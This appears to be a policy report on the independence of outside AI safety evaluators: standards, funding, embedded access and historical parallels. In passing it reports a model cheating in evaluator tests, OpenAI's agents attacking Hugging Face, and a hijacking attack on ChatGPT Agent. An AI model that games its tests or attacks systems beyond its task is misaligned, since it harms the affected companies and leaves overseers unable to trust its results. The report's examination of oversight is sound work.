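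Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise what AEF-1 requires of the work itself. The assessor must at least be able to ask the model any questions it likes, and ideally can examine the model's internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also have analytic autonomy, meaning it decides the scope of the evaluation, the methods and how to present the results.

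Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes other rules on the assessor's ties. Under section 2.2, the company that provides the system must not have organisational or financial control over the assessor. Section 2.4 requires the assessor to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and a checklist includes whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or its direct competitors. The assessor only has to disclose an equity stake held by a competitor, whereas control by the provider breaches a minimum condition.

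OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, although AEF-1 advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end had only four business days, as NPR found in SecureBio's AEF-1 disclosure. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure let readers see how rushed the assessment had been. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take legal mandates. SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly 15 business days between first access and the final report, still short of 20.

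The Forum's members wrote AEF-1 and fill in the checklist about themselves. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the founders include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the think tank RAND. The first three are also the only early adopters that the Forum names. The assessors thus own the standard for their own independence, much as builders own their safety thresholds. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, so the standard has some support from outside the membership. SecureBio says it treats AEF-1 as a base and follows additional principles of its own in every assessment.

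### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's first post, in November 2026, was about who funds and staffs the Forum's 12 member organisations. He wrote that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies, a charity funded by their investors and an environmental inspector had the same connections.

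The analogy is fair about appearances but weaker as evidence about findings. Many of these charities fund evaluators because they worry about AI, and such evaluators may be more inclined to exaggerate a danger than to hide one. A shared outlook can still do harm, since evaluators who worry mainly about catastrophe may give little attention to everyday problems such as biased hiring software. Bak-Coleman discloses that he mapped these connections with extensive help from AI, and he invited corrections.

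People involved in the Forum replied by pointing him to AEF-1. He responded in December with five criticisms of it.

The first is about employment. The checklist asks whether staff *simultaneously* work for the provider or a competitor, so someone who left OpenAI last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The wording that Bak-Coleman quotes supports him. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. In one of his examples, a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job. In his main example, a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of that company, and the checklist answer was still "No". But his source is METR's own disclosures, so METR had apparently told readers about the talks.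 The general duty in section 2.4 can cover what the checklist misses if the assessor is candid.

He also argues that AEF-1 bars a provider from controlling its assessor but doesn't bar the provider's competitors from doing so. The quoted text supports this too. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but AEF-1 would not stop the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing published shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He prefers the rule used by two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. AI assessors could do the same by having someone without such ties decide the conclusions.

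Bak-Coleman also considers AEF-1 too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job there at four times his salary. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. A duty to disclose potential conflicts surely covers it, but that duty relies on the judgement of the person with the conflict. A specific question would leave less room for excuses.

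The other two criticisms are about influence that disclosure can't remove. An assessor may soften a report because it hopes for access to the next model, and its donors may own shares in AI companies without readers knowing. AEF-1 could address the second problem with a question about the holdings of at least the largest donors. It has no comparable remedy for the first, because an assessor that discloses its wish to work with the builder again will still want to just as much.

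These criticisms show that a completed AEF-1 checklist is weak evidence that an assessor has no conflicts of interest. Adding a few questions to the checklist could address the first two, and probably the third and fifth.

### Control of the design and control of the infrastructure

AEF-1 assumes the assessor already has access. Adan and colleagues ask who can get access and on what terms. Their framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), distinguishes two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what to report. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test requires. The framework treats a charitable grant as the assessor's own resource, because the donor generally can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. Free credits from a technology company give the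 assessor only partial authority.

Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three of the researchers coded each project separately and then settled their differences. In Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, African teams designed the tests but relied on outside providers to run them. All three projects reached only partial independence, as did Lelapa AI, a South African company that ran its tests on free Microsoft credits.

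Only two projects had high independence, and their teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a grant to buy about 20 hours of processor time for a study of speech recognition. The South African team behind SAfriSenti used its institutions' own computers, some rented capacity and volunteers. Neither project needed much money by AI industry standards. Elsewhere, a shortage of computers was not always the obstacle. A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics card, but no African author had a role in the design or analysis.

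Evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were therefore never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues warn that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also describe it as a pattern in a few cases, not a statistical result. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, though Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

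To see whether the pattern was limited to Africa, they examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes, which had ten members. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), Kenya's institute created tasks about fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran and scored them. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so national wealth does not fully explain who runs the tests. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

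The division of work may have affected quality. In the same exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers, who speak Kiswahili, were well placed to notice scoring errors in that language but did not control the scoring software. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors.

### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 seem to solve the problem of access, but they have to rely on the builder for almost everything else, including office space.

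On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked AI companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them say where they disagree. They also asked for:

- no ownership or governance of the evaluator by AI companies, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on the findings;
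- access equal to that of the company's own senior staff who do similar work, with exceptions for customers' data;
- direct communication with the company's board;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Some of the letter's signatories lead organisations that would do this work, so they have an interest in the terms. The letter rules out ownership by AI companies in general, which would include a competitor of the company under assessment. This closes one of the gaps Bak-Coleman later found in AEF-1.

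Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded evaluation. NPR reported that Accenture also helps another part of Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. If that business is significant, the arrangement fails the letter's condition on commercial ties. Accenture would also struggle to qualify as a Type A inspection body if the promotional contract could influence its findings. In Accenture's favour, it comes from outside the small circle of AI safety organisations, and as a large firm with many other clients it may need Anthropic's goodwill less than a small non-profit does. But it has a reason to want customers to trust Anthropic's products, and a relying party can't tell how well it separates its evaluation work from its promotional work.

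OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors have changed quickly. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a trial between 21 July and 11 August. They received what they called "a deep level of access" to internal systems, but worked under escort on OpenAI-issued devices, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with the terms of the summer trial and with the open letter.

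| | Summer trial | Apollo, November | Open letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Findings and evidence |
| What the company may remove | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Only certain kinds of sensitive information, for a limited time |
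| Can the assessor reveal that something is missing? | Not independently | Yes, and it can explain how this affects its conclusions | Not stated |
| Conversations with staff | Some technical staff | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with others | Direct and one-to-one with relevant staff |

Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on the trial's because readers know that OpenAI removed some evidence and can be cautious about the conclusion. Readers of the trial's summary could not know that anything was missing. Company review predates embedding. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which evaluators could publish after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and the company wrote its own summary of their main findings.

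One of Apollo's terms still gives OpenAI considerable control. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but the most important warnings may start as remarks that no document supports. Boeing's simulator test is an example of how much can depend on what employees tell a regulator.

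Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both the objection and the reply. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet OpenAI's promise of employee-level access.

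OpenAI also has a legitimate concern. CNA notes that AI companies worry evaluators could take secrets to their rivals. This justifies limits on what evaluators can take out of the building or publish about a company's methods. It is a weaker reason to keep them away from employees, who could answer questions about safety without revealing how to train a model.

The four assessors are also studying largely different subjects, so their reports will be only a limited check on one another. Apollo is studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR has two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Its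 role is therefore closer to helping OpenAI than to judging it for the public.

### The OpenAI dismissals

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who feel able to speak. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the incident from outside.

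Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job", The Indian Express reported. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied leaking any. Wang warned that the dismissals would discourage others from raising concerns.

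OpenAI gave a different account, saying that a thorough investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also said it generally keeps employment matters private.

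Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published the necessary evidence. Balesni and Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR, but OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors in November, which counts in its favour.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may have become more cautious about what they tell an assessor, because they do not know exactly what is allowed. A written rule on what staff may share with embedded evaluators would help both sides. The open letter asks for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but its list of conditions does not include the same protection for employees who talk to them. American aviation law now gives some similar protection to the Boeing employees who represent the regulator.

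### Free access without a fee

METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products, and it chooses its own research methods. It therefore does well on money and method, and it is open about its other ties to the companies. In disclosures that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that free computing and work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some people directly involved in the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and METR shares a research centre with some AI company employees.

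If METR's free use of AI products counts like the provider credits in the study by Adan and colleagues, METR has design authority but only partial infrastructure authority. No project in that position in the study had more than partial independence. METR could improve its position by using donations to pay for computing power, but the question of who the donors are would remain. It could not buy access to an unreleased model, because builders do not sell that access at any public price.

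This dependence does not seem to have silenced METR. It published unflattering findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and about Anthropic's risk report, and OpenAI invited it back after the first. This is good evidence that METR will publish embarrassing findings, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a finding that could stop a launch. METR's published record also can't show which questions it decided not to ask.

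### Government institutes that need consent

A government institute does not need an AI company's money, and the company does not appoint the institute's managers. The institute may still need the company's consent to assess its systems. OpenAI, for example, works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute under voluntary agreements (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

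Testing done with a developer's consent can be useful. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and later tested the released version. It found two new security flaws, which it at first thought attackers could not exploit. It then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, in an attack that succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI published this account itself, so its agreement with CAISI did not prevent an unflattering result from becoming public.

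But a company that can decline a test can also choose which models an institute sees before release, and when. It is most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result, so the tests that take place may make the industry look better than it is. A legal power to require access would solve this problem.

Government institutes also have their own interests. A ministry that wants its country to lead in AI may not welcome a damaging report about a national champion, and a security agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret. The test questions in the table at the start of this section therefore apply to governments too, with "the builder" replaced by "the minister". An institute with a fixed budget, a director whom ministers can't easily dismiss and a duty to publish would pass more of those tests than one that works at a minister's discretion.

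## How assessors become separate from the firms they assess

Assessors have usually become independent when the firms they assess lost control over who chose and paid them, and rarely because someone asked them to be more honest. Boiler inspectors and product testers became independent this way in the nineteenth century. Credit rating agencies lost much of their independence in the 1970s, when the companies they rated began making both decisions.

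### Boiler owners and fire insurers

In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the German state of Baden, killing the boiler attendant and seriously injuring four other men. According to Meile der Innovationen, a German website on the history of innovation, the cause was a crack that an inspector could have found in time. Prussia had required approval of steam boilers since 1831 and regular inspections by officials since 1856, but Baden had no inspections.

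On 6 January 1866, 22 companies in Baden founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers, according to TÜV SÜD (2016), the company that grew out of it. They followed the model of a similar body that engineers and mill owners in Manchester had started in the 1850s. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* describes a voluntary scheme, paid for from pooled resources, that succeeded so well that state inspections ended. By about 1900, Germany had 28 such associations, whose 273 engineers monitored 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV*. The associations later took the name TÜV, from the German for "technical inspection association".

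The inspected firms still paid for the inspections, but they paid through an association. A brewery that disliked a report could leave the scheme, but it could not simply hire a more lenient engineer. Members also used boilers rather than selling them, so an owner with a false clean report had a dangerous boiler on his own premises. This gave him a good reason to want an accurate report. An AI company has a weaker reason, because much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on other people.

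American fire insurers had a more direct stake in accurate tests. In 1893 they hired William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer, to examine the electrical installations at the Chicago world's fair. The next year, with their backing, he founded the testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Insurers had to pay for fires caused by any faulty cable the bureau approved, but they lost no sales when it rejected a cable.

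The insurers were still not neutral, because they gained little from a useful new product and lost a lot from a fire. A laboratory under their control might therefore reject safe products along with dangerous ones. But a shopper who knew that insurers backed the laboratory could tell that any bias was likely to be towards strictness, and most people would rather have electrical cable tested by a laboratory that was too strict than by one that was too lenient.

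Insurers could play a similar part in AI. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), he suggests that insurers might require audits before covering AI companies or businesses that depend on AI. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose lower premiums for companies that pass credible assessments, but warn that AI risks can be global, which makes them harder to insure than car accidents. They also want clear liability laws. Without such laws, an AI company may not have to pay for the harm its model causes, and its insurer then loses nothing when an assessment is wrong.

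TÜV companies and UL now earn fees from the firms whose products they test. The German broadcaster DW recalls press reports about an artificial hip that TÜV Süd had certified for its manufacturer. TÜV Süd's Brazilian subsidiary also certified a mining dam at Brumadinho in Brazil as stable a few months before it collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors alleged that the mine's owner, Vale, had dropped another consultancy that refused to certify the dam. A Baden brewery could not easily have dropped its assessor in this way in 1866. TÜV Süd has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

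### Credit ratings and the switch to issuer-pays

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. John Moody began publishing bond ratings in 1909, and for about sixty years rating agencies earned most of their money by selling their publications to investors. Moody's started charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. The economist Lawrence White has suggested that photocopiers were one reason for the change, because they let investors share ratings that only one of them had bought.

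Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used the four years between the two switches to compare the ratings that S&P and Moody's gave to the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the quality of borrowers would not easily explain why the difference in ratings disappeared.

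S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that created a stronger conflict of interest, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the borrower was of lower credit quality. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. The study does not establish that the lower ratings were more accurate, since an agency that sells to investors may be too cautious, and it covers only one switch by one agency. Still, it is good evidence that who pays can change an assessor's answer even when the assessor, its staff and the thing it assesses stay much the same.

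Issuers had paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities for more than thirty years before the arrangement contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. In the 2000s, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Policy researcher Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how, if one agency would not give a bundle the top rating, AAA, the bank took it to another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and that 83% of the mortgage securities it rated AAA that year were later downgraded. Investors who had relied on the ratings suffered large losses.

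Fees were only part of the cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and financial rules encouraged investors to hold highly rated securities without looking closely at them. But the market for these securities made the conflict of interest worse. A manufacturer might issue bonds every few years, whereas a handful of banks brought the agencies new securities every week, so an agency that offended one bank could lose a great deal of future work.

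The US Senate voted in May 2010 to create a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind. The final law asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in December 2012 and did not set up the board.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence that assigning assessors to firms can work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly reports from private auditors they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that tested different rules.

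The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the existing one. The reform had several parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and the fee was high enough to cover proper measurements.
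- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants, about a fifth of them, and repeated the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed closely with the engineers' readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made up passing numbers instead of taking measurements.

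Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under that system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the existing system, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. A standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary among plants. The average reduction is moderate, but studies of auditing rarely find any change in what the auditors measure. The reduction probably depended on the regulator, which received the reports and could shut down a plant that polluted heavily.

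Because plants were randomly assigned to the reformed system, Duflo and colleagues can attribute these differences to the reform as a whole. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so better results did not require more honest auditors.

The design cannot show how much each part contributed. Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all began together, so any one of them might have produced most of the effect, or each might have depended on the others. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, but for every auditor in the reformed system at once, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that may have changed between the two years. The fixed fee may also have mattered in itself, because an auditor who can afford to take a proper measurement may take one regardless of who pays.

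*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat by Duflo and colleagues, in which government inspectors visited a random set of plants more than twice as often. The inspectors issued more citations, but average emissions did not fall significantly. The experiment tested government inspections, not repeat checks on private auditors, so it does not settle which part of the first reform mattered. It is some evidence that more visits alone would not have been enough.

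In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in its own rules for environmental auditors.

### Why leniency can pay

An honest assessor can end up writing false reports when accurate ones have a higher expected cost. Suppose an assessor finds a serious fault, and the company it is assessing is likely to bring it $5 million in future fees. An adverse report raises the chance of losing those fees by 40 percentage points, an expected cost of $2 million. A false clean report has a 5% chance of being exposed, with a $10 million penalty, so its expected cost is only $0.5 million.

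| | The company chooses its assessor | Someone else assigns the work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an adverse report | 40% × $5 million = $2 million | $0 |
| Expected cost of a false clean report | 5% × $10 million = $0.5 million | 5% × $10 million = $0.5 million |
| Cheaper report | False clean report, by $1.5 million | Adverse report, by $0.5 million |

Leniency pays until someone else assigns the work. The assessor's character, the fault and the penalty are the same in both columns.

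A government that leaves the choice with the company has to rely on punishment. In this example, honesty is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $40 million or the chance of exposure exceeds 20%. Actual penalties can be much smaller. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost of such a fine is about $37,000. Penalties for the credit rating agencies came years after the crisis and never threatened their survival.

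Paying assessors from a central fund is not enough by itself, because they can still lose next year's work if the firm they assess chooses who does it. It works better for a regulator to choose the assessor, even if the firm pays, because the assessor then has less reason to please the firm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and charge the firm for it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Central payment mainly adds protection against firms that pay late, dispute the bill or make payment depend on the result.

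Assignment can also tempt assessors to do as little as possible if their fees and future work are both secure. Suppose a thorough assessment costs an assessor $0.2 million more than a careless one, which will miss the fault, and exposure would cost $10 million. With a 5% chance of exposure, the careless assessment has an expected loss of $0.5 million, so thorough work is still cheaper. If the chance falls to 1%, the expected loss falls to $0.1 million and the careless assessment becomes cheaper. The repeat checks in Gujarat may have been as important as the random assignment because they made exposure more likely.

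The calculation leaves out professional pride, which keeps many assessors honest at their own expense. But companies that choose their assessors will tend to drop the strict ones over time, so the market can become lenient even if no assessor changes its standards.

### METR's refusal of fees

METR, the non-profit that found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its tests, does not charge a fee for its assessments. It started as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Beth Barnes founded the team after leaving OpenAI in 2022. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would separate from the center, and it became a standalone non-profit called METR that December.

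Leaving the Alignment Research Center gave METR its own management and budget, which let it decide whose money to accept. The center did not sell AI models, so the move did not cut a tie to a firm that METR assesses. METR's decision about whose money to accept did more for its independence than the move itself.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes wrote in an earlier fundraising post, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now says that it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Under the old rule, METR could have received almost half its funding from people whose shares would gain from a good report.

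Refusing fees is expensive. Barnes explained that METR needs people who understand how companies train and safeguard their newest models, and competes for them with those companies, which pay extremely well. Yet METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative connected with the TED conferences), several foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. With so many sources, METR could probably afford to lose any one of them.

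AVERI has a similar policy. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, and it took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, but it accepts free use of models from six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports this from an exchange in which Brundage was asked who had paid.

An assessor funded by donations instead of fees has no client income to lose, but it still depends on the builder for access. The builder therefore keeps much of the choice of who assesses its system.

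Donors also probably could not pay for every assessor. One well-known organisation raised $71 million in a year when AI accidents were in the news. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators need "a viable business model". If every important AI product needs an assessment each time it changes, somebody will have to pay for assessments regularly.

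### Commercial evaluators

Commercial assessors usually use an issuer-pays model, in which the company being assessed pays the assessor. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan points out that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. She wrote one of the two laws on AI assessors that California's governor signed in September 2026 and was behind the other.

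Scale AI shows how complicated a commercial evaluator's interests can be. In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose the company as its first outside evaluator. Scale mainly sold training data for AI, so the companies that might want a test were also its potential customers. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, a company could have its model tested once and then decide whether to share the results with the government. The government would therefore see mostly the results that companies were happy to share. Four months later Meta, which builds AI models, bought 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive joined Meta.

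Defenders of commercial assessment can point out that large accounting firms and testing laboratories often have enough clients to risk offending one of them. Assessors who specialise in the most advanced AI are less able to take that risk, because so few companies build such systems. If an assessor works equally for six of these companies, each provides about 17% of its income.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes a market with more government control. The government would set safety standards that describe the outcome it wants and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would opt in to gain public trust and clearer legal treatment. Competition between IVOs could attract skilled people and lead to faster, better tests.

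Scholl objects that this repeats the mistake with credit ratings. The US government officially recognised the rating agencies too, but banks still went to whichever agency would give them an AAA rating. He is right about the incentive, but under Fathom's plan an IVO that performs badly can lose its licence, which could be worth far more to a small IVO than the $10 million in the example. The government has to notice the failure first, though. Lenient credit ratings looked fine for years, until house prices fell, and a lenient assessment of a rare AI danger could look fine for just as long.

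American states are starting to write these systems into law. California will designate IVOs but does not require AI companies to use them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. Compulsory audits guarantee assessors an income, but if developers can choose their auditors, the law will recreate the arrangement that produced the false pollution reports in Gujarat.

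### Pooled funds and clearinghouses

Several proposals would take the choice away from AI companies while still making them pay.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025 | AI companies, with some charitable money | An independent fund | No |
| Federation of American Scientists, September 2026 | AI companies that opt in | A federal clearinghouse | No |
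| Kalkar and colleagues, November 2026 | AI companies, through fees set under a new law | A committee of the fund | Yes |

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. For companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

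The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, would provide the first money and bring the founding members together, so the fund could start quickly without waiting for a law. But without a law, a company could stop contributing after a bad report. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has a comparable weakness. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, and separate trustees protect the board's members from dismissal. But the board will eventually run out of money unless Meta keeps adding more.

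The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a new federal body that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Private auditors would do the technical work under government oversight. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to testing by a government agency because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

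Paying the fees would be voluntary, which makes the plan easier to pass but limits what it can achieve, because the companies with most to hide have the least reason to join. They would have more reason to if large customers or insurers refused to deal with companies that stayed out, much as retailers can refuse to stock an electrical product without a safety mark.

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete scheme, in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance, scaled to the amount and difficulty of the work. One body would decide which independent verification organizations (IVOs) are qualified for each kind of assessment. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees and, through a committee whose members serve fixed terms, decide which IVO gets each job.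 Neither the companies nor the IVOs would have a say in running the fund.

Before an assessment, interested IVOs would submit plans for carrying it out. The committee would first rule out technically inadequate plans and only then compare prices, so that an IVO could not win by offering a cheap, superficial test. If several IVOs were qualified, the work would rotate among them or go to the winner of an open competition. The company could object to an IVO that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

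The fund would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work. The amount would not depend on whether the result was favourable, or rise with the number of faults found. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating accidents, and neither the companies nor the original IVO could block its use. The scheme thus has versions of three parts of the Gujarat reform: assignment, central payment and repeat checks.

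Drug regulation offers a precedent for compulsory fees. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and a company whose application is rejected cannot take it to a rival regulator. Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in their proposal, since some of them belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could gain work from the fund they propose. Most of the bodies in their plan do not exist yet, and a legislature would have to create and fund them before the first assessment.

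### Donors, political control and expertise

Money from a donor can influence an assessor much as money from a client can. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, lists its larger donations on its *Support us* page. They include five gifts from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving since March 2025, totalling about $34.6 million. An organisation in that position might hesitate to publish something its main donor would dislike, even if the donor had never asked for a particular result.

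Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and that nobody yet knows how best to control them. An assessor can reduce the problem by finding donors who disagree with one another, or by asking for multi-year grants with no conditions. Epoch deserves credit for listing its donors, so that readers can at least take them into account.

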